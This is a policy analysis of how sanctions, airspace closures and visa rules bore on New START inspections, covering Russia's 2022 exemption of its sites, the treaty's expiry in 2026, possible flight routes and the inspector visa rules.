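# Sanctions, Flight Bans and Visa Barriers as Obstacles to Arms Control Inspections

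## New START inspections and how they stopped

In an arms control inspection, officials from one state visit another state's military sites under a treaty to check that the weapons there match what the owner has declared. Inspectors need visas, an aircraft and permission to cross the countries on their route, and governments at odds over a war restrict all of these for reasons unrelated to the treaty. In August 2022 Russia closed its nuclear sites to American inspectors, citing such restrictions as a reason. Western governments had barred Russian aircraft from their airspace and tightened their visa rules in response to the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia argued that its inspectors could no longer reach the United States while Americans could still reach Russia. An agreement on artificial intelligence that provided for visits to data centers would depend on the same flights and visas.

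### What the treaty limited and what inspectors counted

The treaty in dispute was New START, the last agreement to cap the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. The two countries signed it in Prague on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011, according to the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The US Senate had approved it by 71 votes to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). In February 2021, near the end of its ten-year term, the two governments agreed to extend it by five years, the most its text allowed, to 5 February 2026.

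New START limited each side to 700 deployed land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers, with no more than 1,550 warheads on them. Each side could also have no more than 800 missile launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Both sides met these limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018. The figures below are from the US State Department, as cited by Wan in *Bilateral and multilateral nuclear arms control*, a chapter published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

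| | Limit | Russia, Feb. 2011 | Russia, Sept. 2022 | US, Feb. 2011 | US, Sept. 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 700 | 521 | 540 | 882 | 659 |
| Warheads on them | 1,550 | 1,537 | 1,549 | 1,800 | 1,420 |
| Launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 865 | 759 | 1,124 | 800 |

The United States had to make most of the cuts. Russia began under two of the three limits, and in its last declaration, in September 2022, it reported one warhead fewer than the maximum. If that declaration had undercounted by two warheads, by mistake or deliberately, Russia would have been in breach.

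Satellites are poor at finding an error of that size. They can watch missile silos, submarine ports and air bases, and the treaty barred both sides from hiding their forces from them. But one missile can carry several warheads, each in its own reentry vehicle (the casing that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere). These sit under the missile's nose cover, inside a silo or a submarine's launch tube, so a missile with one warhead looks the same from orbit as a missile with six. Bombers did not pose this problem, because the treaty counted each as one warhead whatever it carried.

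New START allowed each side eighteen inspections a year. Up to ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) explains how these worked at a missile base. Twice a year, each government handed over data that included the number of warheads at every missile and submarine base. When inspectors arrived, the host declared the number of reentry vehicles on each deployed missile at the base. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its reentry vehicles themselves. The other eight inspections, called Type Two, took place at sites that held only non-deployed weapons, such as storage and repair sites.

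A full year of Type One inspections would have checked ten missiles, only about 2 percent of the 540 deployed missiles and bombers Russia had in September 2022. The inspections worked mainly by deterrence, because a host that understated its warheads could not know which missile the inspectors would choose, and one wrong count would have exposed the false declaration. The State Department also concedes that inspections and data together would not have removed all uncertainty about the exact number of Russian warheads.

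The United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections by 1 February 2023, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a survey for the American Society of International Law. All of them took place before the spring of 2020. The treaty allowed each side eighteen inspections a year, or 324 in total over the nine treaty years to February 2020. Both governments plainly valued the inspections, since they used practically the whole allowance while inspections lasted.

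For every visit, the inspecting side drew its team from a list of inspectors the other side had approved. Inspectors and aircrew held visas for the host country, and their aircraft had a diplomatic clearance number, which let it enter the host's airspace as an official flight. The aircraft flew over transit countries, sometimes stopping in them, and landed at a point of entry, an airport named in the treaty. From there the team travelled to the site. The host government controlled the visas, the clearance and the reception on the ground, but it had no control over the transit countries, which were not parties to New START.

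### From the pandemic pause to the exemption

The United States and Russia first suspended inspections in March 2020, by agreement, because of COVID-19. Russia had last announced a visit to the United States on 25 February 2020, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). Data exchanges and notifications continued. From mid-2021 the two sides discussed restarting inspections but could not agree on how to do so, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group.

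After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States broke off a separate dialogue on strategic stability, which was meant to prepare a successor treaty, but New START remained in operation. The two sides exchanged data in March and September, and Russia gave notice in April before it tested a new heavy missile, the Sarmat.

In June 2022 the United States decided not to renew the pause in inspections. It has maintained that it was ready to receive Russian inspectors from that month. In August it notified Russia that it intended to carry out an inspection, and Russia responded by withdrawing all its sites from inspection.

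Accounts of when Russia declared the exemption differ by a day. The survey for the American Society of International Law, which relies on the State Department's January 2023 report to Congress, puts the American notice on 8 August and the Russian exemption on 9 August. The Russian Foreign Ministry dated its own notice to 8 August and published its explanation that evening. The ministry is a reliable source for the date of its own notice, so the American notice probably went out on 8 August or shortly before. There is no doubt that the American notice came first. The Federation of American Scientists' *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double* also describes the exemption as a response to the notice, and adds that Russia used a clause the parties had seldom invoked.

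### The Russian statement of 8 August 2022

Russia made its case in *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022). The ministry announced that Russia was temporarily exempting all facilities subject to inspection under the treaty, along with the places where each side could exhibit its weapons to the other. It cited a paragraph in the treaty's protocol that permits such exemptions "in exceptional cases" and for purposes not inconsistent with the treaty. The United States later disputed that the paragraph could cover all of a country's sites at once.

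The ministry's stated reasons were that the United States was pressing to restart inspections "without prior arrangement" and on terms that in practice deprived Russia of its right to inspect American territory. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister who spoke for Russia on arms control, made the same complaint. The Arms Control Association summarised it as an objection to an attempted inspection without prior notice, which cannot be literally right because the United States had sent a notice. Russia objected that the notice came before the two sides had settled how Russian teams would travel.

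The ministry claimed that sanctions had stopped normal air service between Russia and the United States. It said American allies and partners had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft carrying inspectors to the American points of entry, and had not answered when it raised the issue with them. It also said transit countries along the possible routes had tightened their visa requirements, which caused problems for inspectors and flight crews. According to the ministry, American inspectors and crews faced none of these obstacles on the way to Russia.

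The ministry's complaint about visas concerned third countries on the route, and its complaint about closed airspace concerned America's allies and partners. It did not accuse the United States of refusing visas to Russian inspectors. According to the Arms Control Association, Ryabkov's complaint also covered permission to enter American airspace. Much of the later argument over whether Russian teams could travel depends on which complaint is meant, because the United States could answer for its own visas and clearances far more easily than for other governments' decisions.

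The ministry wrote that any discussion of restarting inspections had to proceed from "practical reality", which "primarily" meant the state of COVID-19. It called the situation complicated and not clearly in decline, citing more than 120,000 new cases and 300 to 400 deaths a day in the United States. It said Russia's main priority was the health of its inspectors and aircrews when they visited, and that it took the same approach to Americans visiting Russia. The Federation of American Scientists also reports that Russia called the work on COVID-19 rules for inspections "incomplete".

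This last reason fits poorly with the others. The virus was an obstacle for both sides, so it does not show that Russia was at a disadvantage. Lifting every flight ban would not have removed it, and Russia could still have cited it to keep its sites closed even if its inspectors had found a clear route.

The ministry called the exemption temporary and promised to cancel it "immediately" once the problems were solved. Besides the obstacles it had described, these included "other issues known to the US", which the two governments were discussing in private, so an outsider cannot tell from the text what would have been enough to end the exemption.

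On 16 August, State Department spokesman Ned Price responded that American sanctions were compatible with the treaty and did not stop Russian inspectors from working in the United States. On 1 September, an official of the White House National Security Council said that inspections would have to resume before any formal talks on a successor to New START.

### The cancelled meeting in Cairo

Under the treaty, such disputes could go to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a body of American and Russian officials that dealt with questions about how the parties carried out their obligations. It was to meet at least twice a year unless both sides agreed otherwise, but it had last met in October 2021, according to AP's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections* (2023). The two sides agreed to meet in Cairo from 29 November 2022, more than a year after that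 session, with the return of inspectors among the main subjects.

Russia called the session off. *Russia Delays Meeting on New START* (Bugos, 2022) dates the Russian message to 28 November, the day before the opening. The survey for the American Society of International Law, again following the State Department, dates the postponement to four days before the opening. Russia may have sent a private message first, with the public learning of it on the 28th, though neither account describes two messages.

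Ryabkov told reporters that the decision came from "the political level". He cited the war and technical grievances, including a claim that the United States was not carrying out the treaty in full. Maria Zakharova, the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, blamed the very bad state of relations, for which she held Washington responsible. In early December the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that one could not discuss strategic stability while ignoring events in Ukraine. The commission existed to work through problems such as closed airspace and transit visas, and in August the ministry had insisted that the two sides resolve them. Russia then declined the chance to do so, for reasons that were mostly about the war. This weakens the claim that travel was the real obstacle, although the travel problems may still have been real.

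Ryabkov at first insisted on the word "postponement" for the meeting, but later said, "It's just been canceled." The treaty's protocol required a session no later than 45 days after the date requested. Counting from 29 November, the deadline was 13 January 2023. Russia offered no new date.

### Noncompliance, suspension and expiry

On 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russian compliance. It found Russia at fault for refusing to admit inspectors and for failing to hold the commission's session in time. A senior official told the *Wall Street Journal* that Russia could easily remedy both. The department could not determine that Russia had stayed within the 1,550-warhead limit throughout 2022, but thought it was probably under the limit at the end of the year.

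Russia rejected the findings. In its reply of 8 February, the Russian Foreign Ministry (2023) professed an "unwavering commitment" to New START and told the United States that it would have to deal with Russia as an equal. On 21 February President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, but stressed that it was not withdrawing. Russia gave formal notice of the suspension on 28 February.

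By then the Russian argument had shifted. The Foreign Ministry repeated that sanctions had damaged the treaty's verification procedures, but it put far more weight on its accusation that the United States was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat". It said this had fundamentally changed the circumstances under which Russia had signed the treaty. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty's numerical limits. Opening the airspace to Russian inspectors would have addressed only a small part of these complaints.

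Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits and keep giving notice of missile launches. It stopped supplying everything else, and in March it rejected an American proposal for an emergency session of the commission. The United States declared the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data from the end of March. On 1 June it also began withholding most notifications and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It called these steps countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take to get another state to resume meeting its obligations.

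The effect on American knowledge of Russian forces was noticeable but limited. In January 2025 the State Department reported with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty limits in 2024. It could not say that Russia had kept to them, and thought that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. The United States needed satellites to rule out a large violation, but could not determine whether there had been a small one without inspectors and Russian declarations.

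New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, and the right to inspect lapsed with it. In the autumn of 2025 Putin had offered to observe the numerical limits for one more year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump called the idea good, but his government never formally replied. American and Russian officials discussed the matter in Abu Dhabi as the treaty ran out. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said afterwards that both sides saw a need to start talks as soon as possible. He also dismissed an informal extension. At the same round of meetings, the two sides agreed to restore high-level military contacts, which had lapsed in 2021.

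The main disagreement since then has been over who should take part in a new treaty. The Trump administration wants China included, and a senior US official, Thomas DiNanno, called New START "flawed" partly because it left China out, according to AFP's *Russia, US agreed that renewing nuclear talks necessary* (2026). China has refused to join, and the Kremlin wants the French and British arsenals taken into account. American and Russian representatives met in Geneva on 23 February to discuss a multilateral treaty, and the Americans were due to hold a similar meeting with the Chinese the next day, according to Fakti.bg's *Reuters: US discusses nuclear arms treaty with Russia in Geneva* (2026). By then, the Russian Foreign Ministry held that neither party had any remaining obligations under New START.

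Eight months later, little had changed. On 20 October Peskov called the absence of any treaty framework extremely dangerous, according to An ninh Thủ đô's Vietnamese report *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026); the day before, Trump had said he was ready to discuss denuclearisation with Putin and Chinese president Xi Jinping at the Asia-Pacific summit in China in November. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) cited a Hong Kong newspaper's report that the three governments were discussing a joint commitment to restrict the use of artificial intelligence in their nuclear arsenals. On 16 November the American ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, said a new arms limitation treaty with all the nuclear powers was possible, according to RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026).

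Four days later, Ryabkov lowered expectations, telling reporters in St Petersburg that the three leaders' meeting in China could become a starting point but that there was no reason to think negotiations would begin soon. According to Sputnik's *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启* (2026), he called talk of a formal dialogue unfounded, whether with the United States alone or with China as well.

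## The flight bans and the route to the United States

Russia's complaint about lost air service and closed airspace was broadly accurate in August 2022. Whether these obstacles kept its inspectors out of the United States depends on what the treaty guaranteed, how the bans treated government aircraft, and whether a Russian aircraft could avoid the closed airspace.

### What the treaty promised an inspection aircraft

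Part Five of the New START Protocol governed inspections, Part Four governed notices between the two sides, and the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* set out the travel details. A party had to announce an inspection at least 32 hours before its team was due at the point of entry. The team did not have to name the site until four hours after landing. If the team wanted to inspect a second site on the same trip, the host had to get it there within 24 hours of learning which site it had chosen.

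Governments often take days to clear a foreign official flight, which is too slow for a system based on 32 hours' notice. Each side therefore gave the other's inspection aircraft a standing diplomatic clearance number. The aircraft flew under the call sign START and a number, in the even hundreds for Russia and the odd hundreds for the United States. They carried no more than ten crew. Each side listed the types of airplane it meant to use, and the other had ten days to object. Either side could add or replace a type later, and the change normally took effect after three months. The Bilateral Consultative Commission dealt with any disagreement.

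The host's main duty was to "ensure approval of the flight plan" so that the team could land on time. A flight plan covers the whole journey, so Russia could have argued that the United States had to do more than let the aircraft enter American airspace. But New START could not bind the transit countries, so even on the interpretation most favorable to Russia, the United States had at most a duty to press its allies to let the aircraft through.

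The annex let each government change the flight routes to its own points of entry by giving notice, and move a point of entry to another airport after a three-month delay. If Russia had proposed a longer-range aircraft in early August 2022, or the United States had proposed an airport closer to Russia, the change could have taken effect in early November, about three weeks before the commission was due to meet in Cairo.

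Under START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, the American points of entry were Washington and Travis Air Force Base in northern California, according to a 1997 list from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Soviet teams had used the same two gateways under an earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and a photograph in the FAS history of those inspections shows one team getting off an Aeroflot Il-62, a long-range airliner, in California. *The last levee* (Conrad, 2021) reported that the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the Pentagon body that ran American inspections, still had an office at Travis helping Russian teams under New START. Washington and Travis are therefore reasonable destinations to assume when working out the route.

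American teams also depended on staging posts, but in friendly third countries. Slides in DTRA's *New START Inspection & Escort 101* list Darmstadt in Germany as the western gateway and Yokota air base in Japan as the eastern one, and show Ulan-Ude, near Lake Baikal, as the point of entry for eastern Russia.

### The bans of February and March 2022

Britain closed its airspace to Russian airlines on 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion began. In March it added a wider ban to its sanctions regulations, covering aircraft registered in Russia and aircraft owned, chartered or operated by people connected with Russia. Ministers could license exceptions. Canada closed its airspace to Russian aircraft on 27 February through a notice under its Aeronautics Act. The transport minister could amend the notice as easily as issue it.

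On 28 February the European Union added Article 3d to Regulation 833/2014, its main set of economic sanctions on Russia. The article bars aircraft from landing in, taking off from or flying over EU territory if they are operated by a Russian airline, registered in Russia, or owned, chartered or otherwise controlled by a Russian person or body. Emergency landings and emergency overflights are exempt. A member state's authorities may also authorise a flight for humanitarian reasons or for "any other purpose consistent with the objectives of this Regulation", but the state must tell the other members and the European Commission within two weeks of doing so. Iceland and Norway, which are outside the EU, closed their airspace as well.

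Article 3d does not mention arms control, so a Russian inspection flight had no automatic right of passage, but a member state could still have let one through. The regulation was meant to put pressure on Russia over its actions against Ukraine, and letting Russian inspectors count warheads in Montana would not have reduced that pressure. A government could therefore have defended authorising the flight fairly easily, but it was also free to refuse, because the article does not require member states to authorise any flight.

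President Joe Biden announced the American ban on 1 March, and the Department of Transportation and the Federal Aviation Administration put it into effect by the end of the next day. It covered aircraft that Russian citizens owned, operated, chartered, leased or controlled, or that others operated for their benefit. It applied to both passenger and cargo flights, whether scheduled or charter. The department said the ban closed American airspace to Russian commercial carriers and "other Russian civil aircraft".

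Under START I, inspectors could travel on military transports, even camouflaged ones, instead of civil aircraft, according to the U.S. State Department's *Annex 10 Types of Inspection Airplanes*. The American list included the C-130 and C-17 cargo aircraft and the KC-135 tanker. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the basic treaty on civil aviation, classes aircraft in military, customs and police service as state aircraft rather than civil aircraft, and forbids them to fly over another country without its permission. American law likewise lets foreign military aircraft into the country only when the secretary of state authorises them.

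A Russian military transport carrying inspectors across Canada would thus have needed Canadian consent even in 2019, before the bans made that consent much harder to get. The American ban applied to civil aircraft and left the treaty's standing clearances in place. The United States did not revoke the clearance for Russian inspection aircraft until June 2023, as Al Jazeera's *US cuts data sharing with Russia under New START nuclear deal* reported, so those aircraft still had American permission to land for ten months after Russia closed its sites.

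The Russian government also flies its officials in Il-96 airliners with ordinary civil registrations. The bans mattered more for these aircraft because Article 3d covers any aircraft registered in Russia and has no exception for official business. The American ban allowed exceptions even for civil aircraft. Within days of its start, the State Department approved a Russian government charter to New York to collect members of Russia's UN mission whom the United States had expelled. Lavrov flew there in September 2022 for the UN General Assembly, about six weeks after his ministry announced that inspectors could not reach the United States.

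The two flights show that a Russian government aircraft could reach the American east coast in 2022 when Washington agreed to receive it. Neither is a perfect match for an inspection, because the United States wanted the expelled officials gone and must admit delegates to the United Nations headquarters under its agreement with the organisation.

### How governments applied the bans to Lavrov

Lavrov's trips within Europe show how much depended on each government's choice. He was due in Belgrade in early June 2022. Serbia had kept its airspace open to Russia and wanted him to come, but it is landlocked, and Bulgaria, North Macedonia and Montenegro refused to let his aircraft cross their airspace. He cancelled the visit and called the refusals unprecedented. Of the three countries, only Bulgaria was an EU member bound to apply Article 3d. North Macedonia and Montenegro, candidates for membership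 that had aligned themselves with EU policy, refused under their own authority.

In November 2023 Lavrov wanted to attend a meeting in Skopje, North Macedonia, of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a regional security body to which Russia belongs. This time North Macedonia, as host, let him in. Bulgaria also agreed to let him fly over its territory, on condition that his spokeswoman, Zakharova, was not on board, because the EU had imposed a travel ban on her. The EU's sanctions on Lavrov froze his assets but did not bar him from travelling. He took her along and flew around Bulgaria, over Turkey and Greece. A year later Malta admitted him for the next such meeting, but not Zakharova. It was his first visit to an EU country since the invasion.

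Bulgaria refused the minister permission in 2022 and granted it in 2023 under the same article. Greece applied that article too, but allowed a passenger whom Bulgaria refused. The regulation left the decision to national governments, which decided case by case according to who was travelling and why.

This partly supports the Russian argument and partly weakens it. Closed airspace was a real obstacle, because one unwilling government could block a route, as happened with Lavrov's flight to Belgrade, but a specific request could sometimes remove it. The Foreign Ministry did not name the countries it had approached about the inspection flights or describe its request. Finland would not have agreed in 2022 to reopen its airspace to Russian aircraft in general, but letting through one inspection flight, with a START call sign and an American landing clearance, would have been a much smaller favour.

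### The route from Russia

A state controls the airspace above its land and the sea out to twelve nautical miles (about 22 kilometres). Beyond that, aircraft of every country may fly. Controllers in Norway, Iceland, Britain and Canada direct traffic over large parts of the North Atlantic, but their governments have no right to close the airspace over the open sea to Russian aircraft. The question is therefore whether an aircraft could stay over Russia, international waters and the United States for the whole journey.

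The author calculated the distances below from airport coordinates and rounded them to the nearest hundred kilometres. Real flights are somewhat longer because of winds and air traffic control.

| Route | Approximate distance | Third countries crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow to Washington, shortest path | 7,800 km | Finland, Sweden, Norway, Iceland, southern tip of Greenland, Canada |
| Moscow to Washington over the Barents Sea and the Atlantic | 9,200 km | None |
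| Moscow to Travis, shortest path | 9,400 km | Finland, Norway, Greenland, Canada |
| Moscow to Travis over the Arctic, the Bering Strait and Alaska | 10,500 km | None |
| Ulan-Ude to Travis, stopping at Petropavlovsk-Kamchatsky | 9,400 km | None |
| Petropavlovsk-Kamchatsky to Travis, direct | 6,100 km | None |

The shortest route from Moscow to Washington was closed. It enters Finnish airspace soon after leaving Russia, and every country or territory from there on had closed its airspace or belonged to a state that had.

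The route over the sea runs north from Moscow to the Barents Sea and past the northern tip of Norway, then southwest between Iceland and the Faroe Islands. It stays off the coasts of Newfoundland and Nova Scotia and enters American airspace near New England. The detour adds about 1,400 kilometres, or 18 percent, and roughly an hour and three quarters of flying time. An aircraft that refuelled in Murmansk would then have about 7,800 kilometres left to Washington, the same distance as the direct flight from Moscow. Scheduled Russian flights to Cuba, which had resumed by 2023, follow much the same route down the Atlantic.

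The North Pacific offers an even simpler path. Petropavlovsk-Kamchatsky, on Russia's Pacific coast, faces Alaska across the Bering Sea. An aircraft flying from there to California crosses international waters, the American Aleutian Islands and then open ocean. The only foreign permission it needs is from the United States, not Canada or Japan, which answers the complaint about allied airspace. President Putin also approached the United States from this side in August 2025, when he flew to Anchorage to meet President Trump.

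The best remaining argument for the Russian side is aircraft range. A modern long-range aircraft can fly 9,200 kilometres without stopping, but many transports and older airliners cannot, and an inspection aircraft that used to refuel in Ireland or Newfoundland would have lost those stops. The Pacific route largely solves this problem too. Petropavlovsk is about 3,100 kilometres from Anchorage, and Anchorage is about 3,200 from Travis, so a medium-range jet could make the trip with one fuel stop in Anchorage. The United States would have had to consent to that stop, since Anchorage was not a point of entry on the older lists, and Russia does not appear to have asked for that consent.

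A team from Moscow that detoured through Kamchatka would have flown about 12,800 kilometres to reach Travis, against 9,400 by the shortest path, and most American missile and bomber bases are far inland from there. Long flights need relief pilots, who would have had to fit within the limit of ten crew. An emergency on the Atlantic route might have forced a landing in Iceland or Canada. Article 3d allows emergency landings in the EU, and military aircraft are immune from seizure, but Russia had some reason for caution because a Russian An-124 freighter that landed in Toronto on 27 February 2022 was still stuck there years later.

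These burdens made inspections slower and more expensive, but they mattered much less to a government arranging only a few flights a year than they would have to an airline, which has to fill seats on every flight.

### "Viable air routes"

The United States replied in March 2023, after Russia had suspended the treaty. The U.S. State Department wrote in *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023) that Russian "treaty-designated airplanes have viable air routes" to the United States, that inspectors could also travel commercially, and that no sanctions prevented Russia from fully exercising its inspection rights. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* quotes the same passage as the Biden administration's answer on inspections.

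The department worded its claim carefully. It referred only to airplanes designated under the treaty and did not say that allied airspace was open. Geographically, the claim holds for any designated aircraft with enough range, and for most others if the United States allowed a fuel stop in Alaska. The department named no route, so it was unclear whether it meant the sea routes, which required no other country's help, or had obtained an ally's consent to an overflight. Publishing a map would have made its case much stronger.

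Direct commercial flights between Russia and the United States had ended, but Turkish and Emirati airlines still flew to Russia and to both Washington and San Francisco. By the author's calculation, the trip from Moscow to Washington is at least 10,100 kilometres through Istanbul and 15,100 through Dubai. The flight bans did not block these routes because they applied to Russian aircraft, not Russian passengers, so a Turkish airliner could carry a Russian inspector over Germany and Canada on an ordinary ticket.

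Commercial travel suits a treaty inspection less well than an official aircraft does. The rules on clearance numbers, call signs and flight plans are written for a team that arrives on its own airplane. The inspecting side had to announce its arrival time in advance, and a missed connection in Istanbul could make the team late. Inspectors also carry measuring equipment, which can raise questions at a foreign airport, and the treaty gave them no protection from the authorities of a country that was not a party to it. Under the inspection annex, the host could provide containers at the point of entry where the visiting side kept its equipment under its own locks and seals, to be opened only with both sides present, so a team that had already stored its instruments in Washington could have travelled without them.

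Russia could fairly have called this a poor substitute, since the two governments had agreed on inspection aircraft for good reasons and the American team would still have come to Russia on a military transport. But that objection is about equal treatment, and it is weaker than Russia's original claim that it could not in practice inspect at all.

Much of the evidence that would settle the matter is still private. Neither government has published the routes that the United States proposed, if it proposed any, or the types of aircraft on Russia's list in 2022. Russia's letters asking transit countries for passage are not public, and neither are any replies. Neither side has said whether the United States asked Canada, Finland or any other country to let an inspection flight through.

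It counts more heavily against Russia that, when it closed its own sites in August 2022, it had not sent the United States a single inspection notice with a flight plan since the airspace closures began. Sending one would have been an easy way to test the American promise. If the plan had routed the flight through Kamchatka, the United States would have had to either receive the team or openly break its duty to approve the flight. A refusal would have given Russia a documented violation to publicize and far better grounds for closing its sites than its general account of closed airspace.

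## Visas, health rules and payments

Even with a clear route to the United States, the people on board a Russian aircraft would have needed visas, agreed precautions against COVID-19 and a way to pay for fuel on arrival. Russian officials complained about visas, health rules and payments in August and September 2022. The American government could have solved some of these problems alone, but others depended on countries along the route or on private card companies.

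### Inspector lists, visas and immunity

Under New START, the two sides settled who could inspect long before any visit. Each kept a list of up to 300 inspectors and a separate list of aircrew, all of them its own citizens. According to *New START ABA*, the American government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, the two sides had to exchange their first lists within 25 days of the treaty's entry into force. Each then had 30 days to issue visas and any other papers that the people on the other side's list needed, so that inspections could start by day 60. Either side could amend its lists later, but no more than once every 45 days and with no more than 30 new inspectors and 25 new aircrew each time.

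Inspectors held their visas before their government announced a visit, because 32 hours' notice was too short to obtain them. This also meant that the host could not infer the timing of the next inspection from a visa application.

The host could object to an inspector only if that person was under criminal indictment on its territory, had a criminal conviction, had been expelled by the host, or had previously been removed from the list at its request for breaking the inspection rules. Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, it could raise the same objections after approving an inspector, and the other side then had to recall that person. A war or a dispute over sanctions was not a valid reason. European governments expelled several hundred Russian officials in the spring of 2022, but the United States could not strike any of them off the list on that basis,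 because only its own expulsions counted.

The rules for aircrew were much looser, since the host could reject a crew member for any reason. A government could have obstructed inspections without openly breaking the treaty by rejecting one crew after another. Russia did not accuse the United States of this.

Once in the country, inspectors and aircrew had privileges and immunities similar to those of diplomats, including protection for their papers and correspondence. Their immunity for official acts continued after they went home. The inspection airplane was inviolable, which protected it from seizure under American sanctions. In return, the visitors had to obey local law and could not do business for personal profit. Transit countries did not have to grant any of these protections.

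### Which visas Russia complained about

Ryabkov expanded on the Foreign Ministry's statement the day after it appeared. According to *Russia paused New START inspections ahead of US plan*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, he called the American inspection notice an "outright provocation" and thought it worse for coming during a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He acknowledged that the two sides had settled some issues around restarting inspections and made significant progress on others. He said the remaining obstacles included the lack of normal air traffic, unanswered requests to fly over transit countries, "visa problems during transit" and difficulties in paying for services during inspections.

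Ryabkov said that all this "complicates or even blocks" Russian inspections. Two weeks later, TASS quoted Anatoly Antonov, the Russian ambassador in Washington, as saying that the restrictions "impede, if not block" them. Both men left open the possibility that inspections were difficult but feasible. The ministry had gone further and claimed that Russia had in practice lost its right to inspect.

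Antonov raised transit visas again in early September, and like the ministry and Ryabkov he did not claim that the United States had refused visas to inspectors. Some English-language reports blurred the difference between transit visas and American ones. *Russia Further Pauses New START Inspections* (Bugos, 2022) described a complaint about getting visas and airspace permission from "the United States and its allies". A month later, *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections* (Bugos, 2022) presented it as a problem with the documents needed for inspections in the United States. The Arms Control Association had also reported that Ryabkov complained about entry to American airspace, but in the remarks TASS published he spoke only of the airspace of transit countries.

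Passengers do not need a visa for a country they only fly over, so visas for transit countries mattered only if an aircraft stopped on the way. The routes over the sea to Washington and California crossed no third country. Travellers on commercial flights could change planes in Istanbul or Dubai, and Russian citizens could enter both Turkey and the United Arab Emirates without a visa. In Canada, closed airspace was a much bigger obstacle than visas. Canada normally requires visas of Russians, but its immigration regulations exempt passengers with American visas whose flight to the United States stops only to refuel.

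The complaint made most sense for a flight with an overnight stop in Europe, where the crew would have had to leave the airport to rest. On 25 February 2022 the European Union suspended parts of a 2007 agreement with Russia that had made short-stay visas easier to get. The suspension ended the advantages for Russian diplomats and other officials, including inspectors and military aircrew. They could still apply for visas in the ordinary way, but New START's standing list and 30-day deadline did not apply at European consulates as they did at American ones.

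The EU's broader tightening came too late to explain the Russian decision. On 9 August, the day after Russia's announcement, the prime ministers of Finland and Estonia were calling for limits on tourist visas for Russians. *Restrykcje wizowe dla Rosjan* (Chawryło, Domańska and colleagues, 2022), an analysis from the Polish research institute OSW, linked the debate to growing traffic from Russia into some neighbouring states. On 9 September the EU suspended its whole visa facilitation agreement with Russia, which raised the visa fee from 35 to 80 euros and meant more paperwork and longer waits. At the end of that month the European Commission updated its guidance to member states on Russian visa applications and added instructions for checking Russians at the EU's external borders (*Aktualizace pokynů k obecnému udělování víz ruským žadatelům*, 2022, Czech text). If Russia had planned an autumn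 inspection with a stop in Europe, these measures would have made it harder.

The United States opposed a blanket visa ban on Russians. Babel's *The USA opposed the ban on issuing visas to Russians*, citing Voice of America, reported that the State Department did not want to close escape routes for dissidents and people at risk of human rights abuses. The department also said that more than 5,000 people had come under American visa restrictions since the invasion, which targeted Kremlin officials and those who helped them. An inspector could in principle have been among them, but neither Ryabkov nor Antonov said so when they listed their complaints.

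In June 2023 the U.S. State Department announced that it was revoking the "existing visas" of Russian inspectors and aircrew, which is the best evidence that at least some of them had held valid American visas until then. The department did not say how many had, or whether they were enough to make up a full team. It also refused pending applications, which Newsday (2023) described as applications for new inspectors. If any of these had waited longer than the treaty's 30 days, Russia would have had a legitimate complaint, but neither government has published the dates.

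### The dispute over visas for the United Nations

Russia did complain about American visas that summer, but in connection with the coming session of the United Nations General Assembly in New York. Its ambassador to the UN, Vasily Nebenzya, wrote to Secretary-General António Guterres that, as of 1 September 2022, none of the 56 Russians in the main delegation and advance party had received a visa. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia’s UN envoy demands visas for Russian delegation to UN General Assembly* (2022), he reported the same problem for accompanying journalists and the crew of the foreign minister's aircraft.

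The United States had a treaty duty here too, because its 1947 headquarters agreement with the United Nations requires it to let member states' representatives travel to the headquarters and to grant them visas as promptly as possible, whatever its relations with their governments. Lavrov did receive a visa, but the delay shows that a treaty duty to admit people does not guarantee that a host will issue their visas quickly. Russia could reasonably have worried that Washington would treat inspectors the same way.

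When Russia had a specific complaint about American visas in this episode, Nebenzya made public a letter that gave a number and a date and named the obligation he thought the United States was breaking. Russian officials made no similar complaint about American visas for inspectors, although they were trying in the same weeks to persuade the public that the United States was keeping Russian inspectors out. The most likely explanation is that the United States had issued enough of those visas to leave Russia with little to complain about.

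Delegates apply for a visa for each session, so a host can delay the visas until the meeting is about to begin. Inspectors' visas were supposed to be ready months in advance, and if one was late, someone else on the list of up to 300 names could have gone instead. A few slow applications therefore could not have stopped a visit, though a general refusal to renew visas could have.

### COVID-19 as a second barrier

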